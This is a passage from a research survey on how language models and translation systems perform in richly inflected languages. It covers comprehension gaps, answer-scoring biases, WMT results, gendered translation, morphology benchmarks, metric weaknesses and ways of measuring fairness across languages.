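Once the search has found a passage, the model must read it. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in 18 languages to measure how much the language of a passage matters. The questions, reference answers and models' answers were always in English, so neither case endings in the answers nor differences in how well the models write languages such as Swahili or Quechua could affect the result.

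The 150 articles came from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work in more than 1,000 languages. The main analysis used questions that require inference and scored the answers by token F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The average score was 0.456 for English articles and 0.378 for articles in the 16 target languages, a gap of 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.084), or about 17% of the English score. The target languages do not include Portuguese, which was the comparison language.

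Portuguese, which has plenty of text, had a gap of 0.061. When each target language counts equally, the average gap was 0.016 larger than that for Portuguese. Most of the measured loss therefore comes from switching from English to any other language, including a well-resourced one.

Some of that loss may come from the scoring. The reference answers for the main analysis were based on the English articles, so a model that reads English can reuse their exact words, while a model that reads Portuguese has to translate. If it writes "worried" where the reference has "anxious", it loses points for a correct answer. Two results fit this explanation. The gap was largest for questions that ask for a fact stated in the text, where copying helps most, and even the answers from Portuguese that a model judge had marked as correct scored lower on average than the answers from English.

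Da Silva and Eicher report that the loss also appeared with scores that compare meaning, so differences in wording do not explain all of it. They asked people to choose between two answers to the same question, one from a better-resourced language and one from a less-resourced one, without saying which was which. People preferred the answer from the better-resourced language in 61.6% of 138 clear choices. When a model judge classified the errors, the most common was leaving something out.

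An additional test compared these scores with the models' scores without an article. An English article raised the average score by 0.147, a Portuguese one by 0.087, and one in Fon, a language of Benin, by only 0.006. The test used just 36 questions and four models, but it suggests that the models extracted almost no useful information from the Fon text.

Languages with more available text and data tended to have smaller gaps. Da Silva and Eicher used a published scale of resource classes from 0 (fewest resources) to 5 (most), and the rank correlation between resource class and gap was −0.594 (*p* = 0.015). The gap did not correlate with non-Latin script.

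The evidence for a link with tokenization was inconclusive. The correlation was 0.455 (*p* = 0.077) and fell to 0.100 after adjustment for resource class. The study's "fertility" measure is a token premium calculated with an older OpenAI tokenizer, not with the tokenizers of the five models. With 16 languages, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The result is weaker evidence against an effect of tokenization than a direct test would be, but it does not support the correlation in *The Token Tax*.

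The study did not measure morphological richness, but its Swahili results show that a model can comprehend a richly inflected language well. Swahili is only in resource class 2, yet its gap was about 0.045, smaller than that of Portuguese. Xhosa, a related language with similar grammar and in the same resource class, had a larger gap. Ayacucho Quechua and Aymara, which are both agglutinative and have little text, had the largest gaps, at about 0.120 and 0.109. Fon has very little inflection, but its gap was 0.104.

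The choice of articles may make the gap look smaller than it is. Religious translations make up much of the online text in many small languages, so models may handle this style better than that of a tax form. With short passages from FLORES-200, a general translation benchmark, the gap for one type of inference question was 0.156, compared with 0.126 for the same type in the main test. Only three of the five models were tested on FLORES-200, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable. The languages ranked similarly in both tests (a correlation of 0.763).

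### Simple sentences in 12 languages

Results differ again when the question is also in the user's language. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, tested three models and 480 native speakers with 40 short scenarios in 12 languages. In one scenario, John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary had deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the English items to their own native languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the languages, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

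| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English was not the best language for any of the models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 13 points higher in Turkish than in English, while GPT-4o and Grok-3 scored 4 and 6 points lower. In Turkish, an ending on the name shows who was deceived, which might help a model, but the study did not test this. The poor results for Japanese are close to what guessing would produce, since every question has a yes or no answer.

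Moskvina and colleagues found that models were more accurate in languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish. They chose Spanish partly because the models had done best in it, which makes such a correlation more likely. Their calculation also treats thousands of answers as separate evidence about language distance, although the study covers only 12 languages. The more reliable finding is that a richly inflected language can match or beat English on a simple comprehension task. However, the models are older than those in the Comprehension Gap study, and 40 sentences of one type cannot represent comprehension in general.

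### Scoring the answer

Suppose the system finds the passage about Rubinstein and answers *w Łodzi*, "in Łódź". This is correct and the natural reply to a "where" question. If the reference answer is *Łódź*, exact match and token F1 are both 0, because neither *w* nor *Łodzi* equals *Łódź*. In English, "in Łódź" would share one word with the reference and get an F1 of 0.67.

The same bias affects Turkish, where "in Ankara" is *Ankara'da*. A common scoring script deletes punctuation before comparing answers, turning this into *ankarada*, which does not match *ankara*. Extractive systems are especially likely to lose points this way because they copy the answer from the passage with whatever ending it has there.

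Comparing characters instead of words helps with some names. The last column of the table shows F1 for pairs of adjacent letters or digits within words, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

| Reference | Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Character-pair F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | in Warsaw | Yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Warszawa | w Warszawie | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Ankara | Ankara'da | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
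| Łódź | w Łodzi | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1939 | 1938 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Scoring answers by shared character pairs gives credit to *Warszawie* and *Ankara'da*, whose endings leave most of the name intact. It gives none to *Łodzi*, because the stem changes too and the two forms share no pairs. It also gives a wrong year a fairly high score, so no threshold would accept all the correct answers in the table and reject the wrong one.

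A researcher could list every acceptable form of each answer, but this takes work for every question. Another option is to reduce both answers to dictionary forms before comparing them, which needs software that can identify *Łodzi* as a form of *Łódź*. Either method would still require dates and numbers to match exactly.

A language model can also grade answers, and a good one should treat *w Łodzi* and *Łódź* as the same place. Model grading is less dependable for long answers. Cengiz cites a 2026 study by Karp and colleagues in which a model's marks for written answers in a Polish legal exam differed sharply from the examiners' marks. Grading a legal argument is much harder than matching a place name, so this result does not rule out model grading for short answers. It does mean that researchers should check a model's grades against those of native speakers in each language.

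Human ratings can also be an unreliable standard. In the Comprehension Gap study, two model judges assigned the same detailed error label to 76% of the answers, but each agreed with human raters on only about 48%. The human raters also agreed poorly with each other on how good an answer was. Choosing the better of two answers produced clearer results than rating answers one at a time.

A low exact match or F1 score for a language with case endings may partly reflect how answers are scored. A researcher who finds a 10-point gap between English and Polish cannot tell from these scores how much of it Polish users would notice. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the program only checks which option the model chose, but they don't test whether the model can produce the right word form.

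### Sorbian and Ukrainian at WMT 2025

*Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task LLMs with Limited Resources* (Okabe, Dementieva et al., 2025) describes a competition that tested the same models on multiple-choice questions and on translation. Unlike multiple-choice questions, translation requires models to produce inflected words. Teams had to improve small Qwen 2.5 models (at most 3 billion parameters) in Upper Sorbian, Lower Sorbian or Ukrainian. The two Sorbian languages are richly inflected relatives of Polish and Czech, with about 30,000 and 7,000 native speakers in eastern Germany.

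The Sorbian questions came from official language exams at beginner to advanced level and covered reading, grammar and transcribed listening exercises. Translations from German were scored with chrF++, which compares their characters and words with those of a reference translation. The table shows each team's main entry and the original model without further training.

| System | Parameters | Upper Sorbian translation | Upper Sorbian questions | Lower Sorbian translation | Lower Sorbian questions |
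|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 billion | 13.9 | 42.9% | 12.2 | 45.9% |
| TartuNLP | 3 billion | 86.3 | 58.1% | 78.2 | 57.6% |
| SDKM | 3 billion | 75.7 | 55.2% | 64.3 | 51.7% |
| NRC | 1.5 billion | 87.2 | 29.0% | 78.2 | 32.2% |

The organisers released about 187,000 new translated sentence pairs for Upper Sorbian and 172,000 for Lower Sorbian, and every team also used other translation data. Translation improved greatly, which shows that even a small model can learn to write a richly inflected language. But the test sentences came from the same subject area as the training sentences, so the models would probably do worse on other texts. Question answering improved by only 15 percentage points at most in Upper Sorbian and 12 in Lower Sorbian. Each language had about 200 questions, so the six-question difference between TartuNLP and SDKM in Upper Sorbian could be due to chance.

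The NRC team trained its model only on translation. The model had the best translation score in both languages but answered questions less well than the original model. Okabe and colleagues conclude that training purely on translation damages question answering. The comparison in the table exaggerates the damage because NRC's model has half as many parameters as the original. But the NRC team also reported a negative effect from this training, so model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A Sorbian speaker therefore cannot take a model's fluent translations as evidence that it will answer questions well.

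Only SDKM entered the Ukrainian part, where it did slightly better than the original model in both tasks. Its translations from Czech, a related language, improved more than those from English. The questions came from Ukrainian school-leaving exams in history and in language and literature. In an earlier competition with this type of question, the best model, with 7 billion parameters, answered only 49% correctly. Many of the questions require knowledge of Ukrainian history and books, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model misread the word endings.

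### How large the gap is in recent models

Larger commercial models do far better than those in the Sorbian competition, but they still perform worse in inflected languages than in English. The Comprehension Gap study, published in August 2026, tested models from five laboratories. The table gives each model's average loss in token F1 on the inference questions when the article was in one of the 16 target languages instead of English. It also shows how much that loss exceeded the model's loss in Portuguese.

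| Model | Laboratory | Loss compared with English | Loss beyond Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 0.078 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0.101 | 0.022 |

All five losses are statistically significant, but small differences between the models are not reliable. In three repeated runs on 40 articles, the loss for Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 0.080 to 0.111, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash swapped ranks. The losses may also be larger on text a model has not seen. Across the models, the average loss was 0.086 for articles published after a model's training data ended and 0.076 for older ones, although this difference was borderline significant.

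The panel does not include Turkish, Finnish or Polish. These languages have far more text than Fon or Quechua, so their gaps are probably closer to that of Portuguese, though this is inferred from the link between gap size and the amount of text available. The models were given the right article, so the study's figures exclude failed searches and errors in writing the answer in the user's language.

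Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest gap between English and the 16 languages, but also the highest English score, 0.489. Its average in the 16 languages was therefore about 0.388, slightly above the average of 0.378 for all five models. A provider that chose a model only because it had the smallest gap could give speakers of these languages worse answers.

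## Translation into and out of inflected languages

Translating into an inflected language such as Polish is harder than translating out of it, because the system has to produce the right word endings and the English source often lacks the information needed to determine them. When Polish is the source, the writer has already supplied the endings. A wrong ending in the source also tends to do less harm than one in the output, because neighbouring words in the source may repeat the information, whereas the reader sees the error in the output directly.

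### Choosing endings that English leaves out

One correct Polish translation of "The new doctor called the nurse" is *Nowa lekarka wezwała pielęgniarkę*. To write it, a system has to make these decisions:

| English | Polish | What the system has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| the new | *nowa* | Feminine, singular and in the subject's case, to agree with "doctor" |
| doctor | *lekarka* | The doctor is a woman (a man would be *lekarz*) |
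| called | *wezwała* | Feminine, to agree with the subject, and completed (*wzywała* is "was calling") |
| the nurse | *pielęgniarkę* | The nurse is a woman (a man would be *pielęgniarz*) and the object of the verb |

In the English sentence "The new doctor called the nurse", word order shows who called whom, and both people's gender is left open. The Polish translation is *Nowa lekarka wezwała pielęgniarkę* if the doctor is a woman and *Nowy lekarz wezwał pielęgniarkę* if the doctor is a man, so three of the four words change with the doctor's gender. The case of "nurse" also depends on the verb. It would be *pielęgniarce* after *pomogła* "helped" and *pielęgniarki* after *zadzwoniła do* "phoned". Because the system writes from left to right, it must choose the ending of *nowa* before it writes the noun that the adjective agrees with.

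A system that mixes up the cases might write *Nową lekarkę wezwała pielęgniarka*, which means "The nurse called the new doctor". Only three letters differ from the correct translation. The word order is the same and the endings agree with each other, so a Polish reader who cannot see the English has no reason to suspect a mistake. A single wrong ending can be less dangerous because readers may notice it at once, as in *Nowa lekarka wezwała pielęgniarka*, which has two subjects and no object.

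Older experiments, reviewed by Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, also found that such languages are harder to translate into. Birch, Osborne and Koehn (2008) found that the morphological complexity of the target language helped predict how well the statistical systems of the time translated. Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021) trained systems on synthetic versions of English. With little training data, the systems learned to translate versions with case marking and flexible word order less well than versions with fixed word order and no case marking. This is close to the artificial-language experiment that would separate the effects of grammar from those of data, but the result applies to small amounts of data.

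Translating out of an inflected language can cause the opposite problem. Turkish *çağırdı* means "he called", "she called" or "it called", and an English translation needs one of the three pronouns. At the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), Öztop presented a test of whether systems default to men when translating occupations from Turkish into English, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. The difficulty arises whenever the target language requires a distinction that the source does not make. Inflected languages require more of these distinctions, though some, such as Turkish and Finnish, have no grammatical gender.

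### Gendered forms

In Russian, a man says *ya kupil* for "I bought" and a woman says *ya kupila*. An English review that begins "I bought this drill" does not show which form is right. If a translation system picks *kupil* for a woman's review, the Russian version presents her as a man under her own name, and she will not notice unless she reads Russian.

GENDER1PERSON, a test by Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, measures how often this happens. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for that year's competing systems. The systems translated 1,000 Amazon product reviews from English into Russian and Serbian. Each system received a gender score from −100, if all its reviews were feminine, to 100, if all were masculine. Most systems were biased towards the masculine, and none towards the feminine. Seven systems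 in each language scored between −10 and 10, which counts as balanced on this test.

A balanced score can hide bias, because the systems' choice of gender depended heavily on the product. A system could score 0 if it translated every power tool review as if a man had written it and every lipstick review as if a woman had, but it would give the wrong gender to every woman who reviewed a power tool. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski found that even the systems with balanced totals were biased in different ways for different products.

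Other tests use sentences about a third person. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tests translation from English into Italian with WinoMT, a set of 3,888 sentences balanced between men and women. Each sentence contains a profession noun that English does not mark for gender and a pronoun that reveals the person's gender. The pronoun fits the stereotype for the profession in 1,584 sentences, such as those where a housekeeper is "she", and contradicts it in another 1,584. A system that does better on the first group is relying on the stereotype instead of the pronoun.

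*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) adds sentences with a neutral pronoun, which leave the gender of a person such as a mechanic unspecified. Its target languages are Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian, which mark gender on nouns and adjectives and sometimes on verbs. Either gender is acceptable when the source leaves it unspecified, so the useful measure is how strongly the system prefers one. First-person reviews usually leave the writer's gender unspecified too, so a researcher cannot detect this preference by checking translations one at a time.

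### Whether models can form the words

After choosing a case and a gender, a system still has to produce the right form. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tests this step on its own for Modern Greek. Its benchmark has 500 questions: 300 on verbs, 100 on nouns and 100 on adjectives. Half ask for one form, such as the genitive singular of a noun, and the rest ask for a whole set, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense.

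Each question comes in two versions. In the recognition version, the model chooses among four forms, most of which differ by a single grammatical feature. In the production version, it writes the answer itself. The answer must have the right stress mark, because stress can change a word's meaning, as in *nómos* "law" and *nomós* "prefecture". Where Greek allows two forms, such as the everyday *páfsis* and the formal *páfseos* "of cessation", either counts as correct.

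Perros and colleagues preferred rare words, so that a model would have to apply the rule rather than recall a form from its training text. They classed only eight of the 500 words as common. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts an answer as correct only if every form in it is right.

| Model | Recognition | Production, single forms | Production, whole questions |
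|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 (27B) | 91.2 | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| Sophea-Titan-1 (27B) | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.8 | 72.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0 | 68.5 | 52.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 83.6 | 38.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.4 | 52.3 | 35.0 |
| Krikri-8B (Greek) | 81.6 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Meltemi-7B (Greek) | 76.8 | 9.4 | 13.6 |

A model that recognises the right form often cannot write it. EuroLLM chose the correct answer to 83.6% of the questions but produced complete answers to only 36.0%, so a multiple-choice test in Greek would overestimate how well such a model writes the language.

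The two best models come from the company that built the benchmark. The company excluded the test words from the word-form material used to train Sophea-Genesis-1, but it cannot rule out that they appeared in earlier training text. The best model from another developer is Qwen3.6-27B, at 63.0%. Sophea-Genesis-1 is a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, so its 21-point improvement came from training rather than a larger network. The company has not published the training data or method.

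Sophea-Genesis-1's errors come in clusters. When asked for all six persons of a verb, it wrote 85.7% of the forms correctly. If the errors were independent, it would get all six right in about 40% of these questions (0.857⁶), but it did so in 79.3%. The six persons share a stem, so a model that gets the stem right usually gets the whole set right, while a wrong stem usually leads to several wrong forms. Users will therefore see mistakes recur with particular verbs rather than at random.

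Perros and colleagues suggest that the two models built for Greek do badly because they memorise forms instead of learning rules. Their smaller size may also explain the results, since they have 7 and 8 billion parameters and the others have at least 22 billion. The benchmark covers only open models, which answered without reasoning first, so the strongest commercial systems would probably score higher. It also has no scores from Greek speakers, and a single linguist verified all the answers.

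Invented words are a stricter test of rule learning, because no model can have memorised their forms. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* describes such a test in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Six models and 160 native speakers, 40 per language, wrote the plurals of 30 invented nouns. In a typical prompt, a *sottle* appeared in the garden, then another, and the respondent had to write what there were now two of.

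Native speakers answered 84.8% of the items correctly in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. BERT, an older model not designed to write answers, failed nearly everywhere. The other five models did about as well as people overall and better in English. Some of the invented English words resembled irregular nouns, and both people and models sometimes wrote *sungi* instead of *sunguses* as the plural of *sungus*. Four models got every Spanish plural right.

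The researchers then compared two explanations for the models' results: grammatical complexity and community size. Complexity, which they calculated from a database of language features, rises from English through Spanish and Catalan to Greek. Community size falls from English (about 1.5 billion speakers) through Spanish (488 million) and Greek (12 million) to Catalan (8 million). The models were most accurate in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. Community size fitted these results better, with an AIC of 277.9 compared with 290.7 for complexity. A lower AIC means a better statistical fit, after a penalty for extra parameters.

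This evidence is weak because it covers only four languages. The two explanations predict the same ranking except for the order of Greek and Catalan, and the models' accuracy in those two did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.07). The study's regression also predicts better results for the more complex of two languages with the same number of speakers, but it has four parameters for language and can therefore fit the averages of any four languages perfectly. The number of speakers is also a rough substitute for the amount of training data, since Catalan has a stronger online presence than expected from its number of speakers.

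The study shows that models from 2025 could form regular plurals of unfamiliar words in a richly inflected language. But plurals are an easy case compared with Greek verbs, which have around a hundred forms each, and the MORFES results show how much harder those forms are to produce.

### Two translation models and 52 target languages

Tests of word formation cover only part of the translation task. Hirak and colleagues studied which properties of the target language predict the quality of whole translations. They used NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system with 3.3 billion parameters that covers 202 languages, and Tower+, a language model with 9 billion parameters whose developers trained it further for translation in 22 languages.

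Both models translated 997 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of news, children's and travel texts with professional translations. The main analysis covered 7 source languages (English, Arabic, Italian, Dutch, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese) and 52 target languages, or 364 pairs. For each model, a regression predicted the chrF++ score of a pair from the source language and the factors in this table:

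| Factor | NLLB-200 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| Official support for the target language | – | 15.2 |
| Same script as the source | 5.67 | 10.4 |
| Amount of web text in the target language | 3.34 | 6.28 |
| Genetic distance from the source | −1.24 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Morphological richness of the target (MATTR) | −0.67 (not significant) | −1.97 |
| Head-final word order in the target | −2.58 | −3.14 |

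Genetic distance measures how distantly two languages are related. A head-final language puts the main word of a phrase last, as Turkish puts the verb after its object. The coefficients are standardized, so a language whose MATTR is one standard deviation higher has a Tower+ score 1.97 points lower, all else being equal. For a yes-or-no factor such as official support, the coefficient is most likely the difference between yes and no. If so, morphological richness, as measured by MATTR, would have to be almost eight standard deviations higher to lower the score as much as a lack of official support does.

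Adding official support alone to the Tower+ regression raised the share of variance explained from almost nothing to 45%. Adding the amount of text and the script raised it to 67%, and MATTR added another 2 percentage points. Tower+ beat NLLB-200 in most of the languages it supports and lost to it in every language it doesn't support. The developer's choice of which languages to support therefore mattered far more to Tower+ users than the grammar of those languages.

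For NLLB-200, the MATTR coefficient was not significant (*p* = 0.16). The results section reports this, but the conclusion lists the type-token ratio among the properties that significantly predict the model's quality. The order in which Hirak and colleagues added the variables probably explains the contradiction. MATTR improved the regression significantly when they added it before word order, but its own contribution was no longer significant once they included word order. Languages such as Turkish are both richly inflected and head-final, so the regression cannot fully separate the effects of inflection and word order.

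Even the significant result for Tower+ is less certain than it looks. The regression treats the 364 pairs as independent, but each target language appears seven times with the same MATTR. If the seven scores for each language carried only as much information as one, the *F* value for MATTR would fall from 12.5 to about 1.8, which is not significant. The correct value lies between these two, and a regression that accounted for the repeated languages would estimate it.

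Hirak and colleagues also tested eleven measures of morphological complexity separately, using NLLB-200 translations from English. Only the entropy of words and the entropy of dictionary words, which measure how varied and evenly used the words are, correlated significantly with translation quality. Dictionary-word entropy ignores inflection, because it counts *house* and *houses* as the same word. It is higher in languages that form many compounds and derived words, so its correlation with quality may have little to do with endings.

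Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, had no significant effect in either model once the regression included the other factors. This weakens the argument that fertility is a separate cause of poor performance, an argument based largely on correlations such as those in *The Token Tax*. The result is not conclusive, because fertility overlaps with script, data and MATTR, which the regression already accounted for.

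NLLB-200 scored higher when translating from English than from any of the six other source languages. With the other factors held constant, the difference was 5.2 points for Ukrainian and 7.2 for Turkish, but 8.6 for Vietnamese and 10.3 for Dutch, which have much less inflection. Rich inflection in the source language was evidently not a particular handicap. English may have done best partly because all the FLORES+ texts were originally in English.

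### Searching for a better translation

A translation system normally compares only a few alternatives before it outputs each token. Beam search keeps the *k* most probable unfinished translations at each step and extends all of them. With *k* = 1, the system always picks the most probable next token and cannot change it later.

The number of partial translations a system keeps as it works, *k*, could matter more in inflected languages, where the ending of an early word can depend on later words. Suppose a system translating "The new doctor said she was ready" into Polish gives the masculine *Nowy lekarz* a probability of 0.55 and the feminine *Nowa lekarka* 0.40. The best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after the masculine, which clashes with "she", and 0.8 after the feminine. With *k* = 1, the system keeps only the masculine and produces a translation with a probability of 0.55 ×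 0.3, or about 0.17. With *k* = 2, it keeps both beginnings and finds the feminine translation, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.8, or 0.32.

Hirak and colleagues compared beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. When NLLB-200 translated from English into 124 languages, the widest beam gave the best chrF++ score in roughly half of them. Widening the beam from 1 to 7 also raised the probability of the output more in languages with a higher MATTR (*p* = 0.001). But MATTR did not predict how much the chrF++ score improved (*p* = 0.56), and for Tower+ it did not predict the gain in probability either (*p* = 0.24).

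For inflected languages, a wider beam led NLLB-200 to translations with a higher probability under the model, but not measurably better quality. The paper's conclusion that such languages "benefit more" from a wider beam holds only for probability. A provider could still test several beam widths for each language, since the best width varied greatly and a wider beam mainly takes more time.

### Human ratings at WMT

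WMT runs a yearly competition in which people rate the translations. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues chose texts they expected to be difficult, including opinion pieces, social media threads, video transcripts and fiction. For most languages, professional translators marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. The table gives results for translation from English. It includes Chinese for comparison because Chinese has almost no inflection. It also includes Claude 4 as an example of another large commercial model.

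| Target language | Best system | Its score | Claude 4 | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Italian | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GemTrans | 79.4 | 72.1 | – |
| Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 53.0 | 83.1 |
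| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 47.8 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 86.9 | 82.1 |

Kocmi and colleagues warn that scores in different languages are not directly comparable, because the raters and the systems differ. Comparing a system with the human translation in the same language avoids part of this problem. The best system outscored the human translation in all four Slavic languages but scored below it in Estonian and Icelandic. All six languages are richly inflected, but Estonian and Icelandic have far fewer speakers and much less text, which fits the view that data matters more than grammar. The comparison depends on the quality of each human translation, and the Russian one, which scored 70.5, seems to have been poor.

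The choice of system matters most in the small languages. Claude 4 scored about 5 points below the best system for Ukrainian, but 30 points below it for Icelandic. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems, so the figures are a better guide to the pattern than to current quality.

The Maasai scores show little about how well the systems translate, because even the human translation scored below 10 and the raters hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.17). Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili instead, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak. When translating into Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic.

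Raters can also overlook wrong endings. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found nonexistent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Some raters had penalised whole passages for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, although Serbian uses both. When the researcher rated 40 documents again, Gemini's score fell only from 89.3 to 87.4, but Claude 4's fell from 85.9 to 63.2. A text that sounds natural in places can still have faulty grammar. The system GemTrans had the largest share of idiomatic passages, 5.7% of its words, ahead of the human translation, but it also had errors in 9.6% of its words, many in endings and agreement.

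Another test at WMT25 used 465 hand-written items to examine 55 features of English-Russian translation. The best systems had improved at rephrasing, but wrong verb forms, English word order and overly literal phrases were still common.

For 2026, WMT added several inflected target languages, including Armenian, Belarusian, Kazakh and Northern Sámi. It also planned to have people compare translations directly and rate almost all submitted systems, instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones people would see. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a Cohere translation model, calls the older WMT24++ test mostly "solved" by the best systems and significantly easier than WMT26.

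### How automatic scores misjudge inflected languages

Human ratings are expensive, so most research relies on automatic scores, and each kind has its own weakness in inflected languages.

BLEU counts a word with a wrong ending as completely wrong, and this lowers the score more in languages that use fewer words. In a 20-word sentence that otherwise matches the reference, one wrong ending in the middle lowers BLEU from 100 to 86. In a language that expresses the same content in 12 words, the same error lowers it to 73.

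chrF is more lenient towards wrong endings, but that leniency can hide serious errors. The table scores three translations of "The new doctor called the nurse" against the reference *Nowa lekarka wezwała pielęgniarkę*.

| Translation | Meaning | Words that match | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nowa lekarka zawołała pielęgniarkę* | Correct, with another verb for "called" | 3 of 4 | 77 |
| *Nową lekarkę wezwała pielęgniarka* | Reversed: the nurse called the doctor | 1 of 4 | 77 |
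| *Nowy lekarz wezwał pielęgniarkę* | Correct, if the doctor is a man | 1 of 4 | 60 |

chrF gives the reversed sentence the same score as a correct one, because only three letters differ from the reference. It gives the lowest score to the translation with a male doctor, which is a perfectly good translation of the English. BLEU does not help here. All three sentences score 0 unless the software smooths the result, since none shares three consecutive words with the reference.

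The translation with the male doctor scores low because there is only one reference. In a language where gender affects the adjective, the noun and the verb, a translator's arbitrary choice of gender changes most of the sentence. Additional references can solve this. Bawden and Sagot added references for different possible genders, such as the speaker's, to their test of informal English at WMT25.

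These problems also affect the regressions by Hirak and colleagues, who compared chrF++ scores across 52 languages. If correct translations differ from the reference more often in inflected languages, those languages will score lower even when the quality is the same. This may account for part of the effect of MATTR on Tower+. Hirak and colleagues chose chrF++ because the alternative, a learned metric such as COMET, is unreliable for languages with little data.

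A learned metric, which predicts human ratings, can score *zawołała* and *wezwała* as close in meaning, and it usually agrees with people better than BLEU or chrF does. But it can only judge endings in a language that its training data covers well. Some learned metrics compare the translation only with the source, so they have no reference translation to show which endings the target language requires. Thavarasa, Thevakumar and Sukumar describe the difficulty in the title of their paper in the WMT26 programme, as listed by Machine Translate, "Dropping a Distinction the Source Never Made Is Free".

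Developers can also train a system specifically to score well on a metric. At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. Kocmi and colleagues point out that its training had rewarded high scores on two such metrics. Human raters placed it fifth in Icelandic, with 63.2 points, 24 below the human translation. In Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues note that metrics would probably fail to detect a translation into the wrong variety of Arabic, because their input usually doesn't specify the requested language.

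Some developers now use large language models as judges instead. *North Small Translate* used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate accuracy and fluency separately, without a reference translation. To justify this, the paper cites *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) as evidence that older learned metrics no longer agree well with human raters, while strong language models do.

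Lavie et al. report more mixed findings. Large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but older metrics that use a reference translation were better at scoring individual passages, and all methods had trouble with the diversity of languages. A provider choosing between two systems for Polish could reasonably use a language model as a judge. To find a single sentence that swaps the nurse and the doctor, the provider would do better to add a reference translation or a Polish-speaking reviewer.

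## How to measure unfairness between languages

A provider with a score for each language still has to decide how to compare the scores. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023), in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, count weaker performance in languages with few resources as an allocational harm, meaning an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities. Several formulas can measure this inequality, and they can give different results about which system is fairer because each is based on different priorities.

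In an invented example, a provider has to choose between two question answering systems for four languages. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Language | Share of users | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90 | 82 |
| 2 | 30% | 80 | 76 |
| 3 | 15% | 75 | 72 |
| 4 | 5% | 55 | 68 |

### Six measures

In the formulas below, *s* is a language's score, *p* is its share of users, *n* is the number of languages and *s̄* is the average score with every language counted equally.

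| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap to the best language | *s*ₘₐₓ − *s*ₘᵢₙ | 35 | 14 |
| Worst-language score | *s*ₘᵢₙ | 55 | 68 |
| Ratio of scores | *s*ₘᵢₙ / *s*ₘₐₓ | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Ratio of error rates | (100 − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / (100 − *s*ₘₐₓ) | 4.5 | 1.8 |
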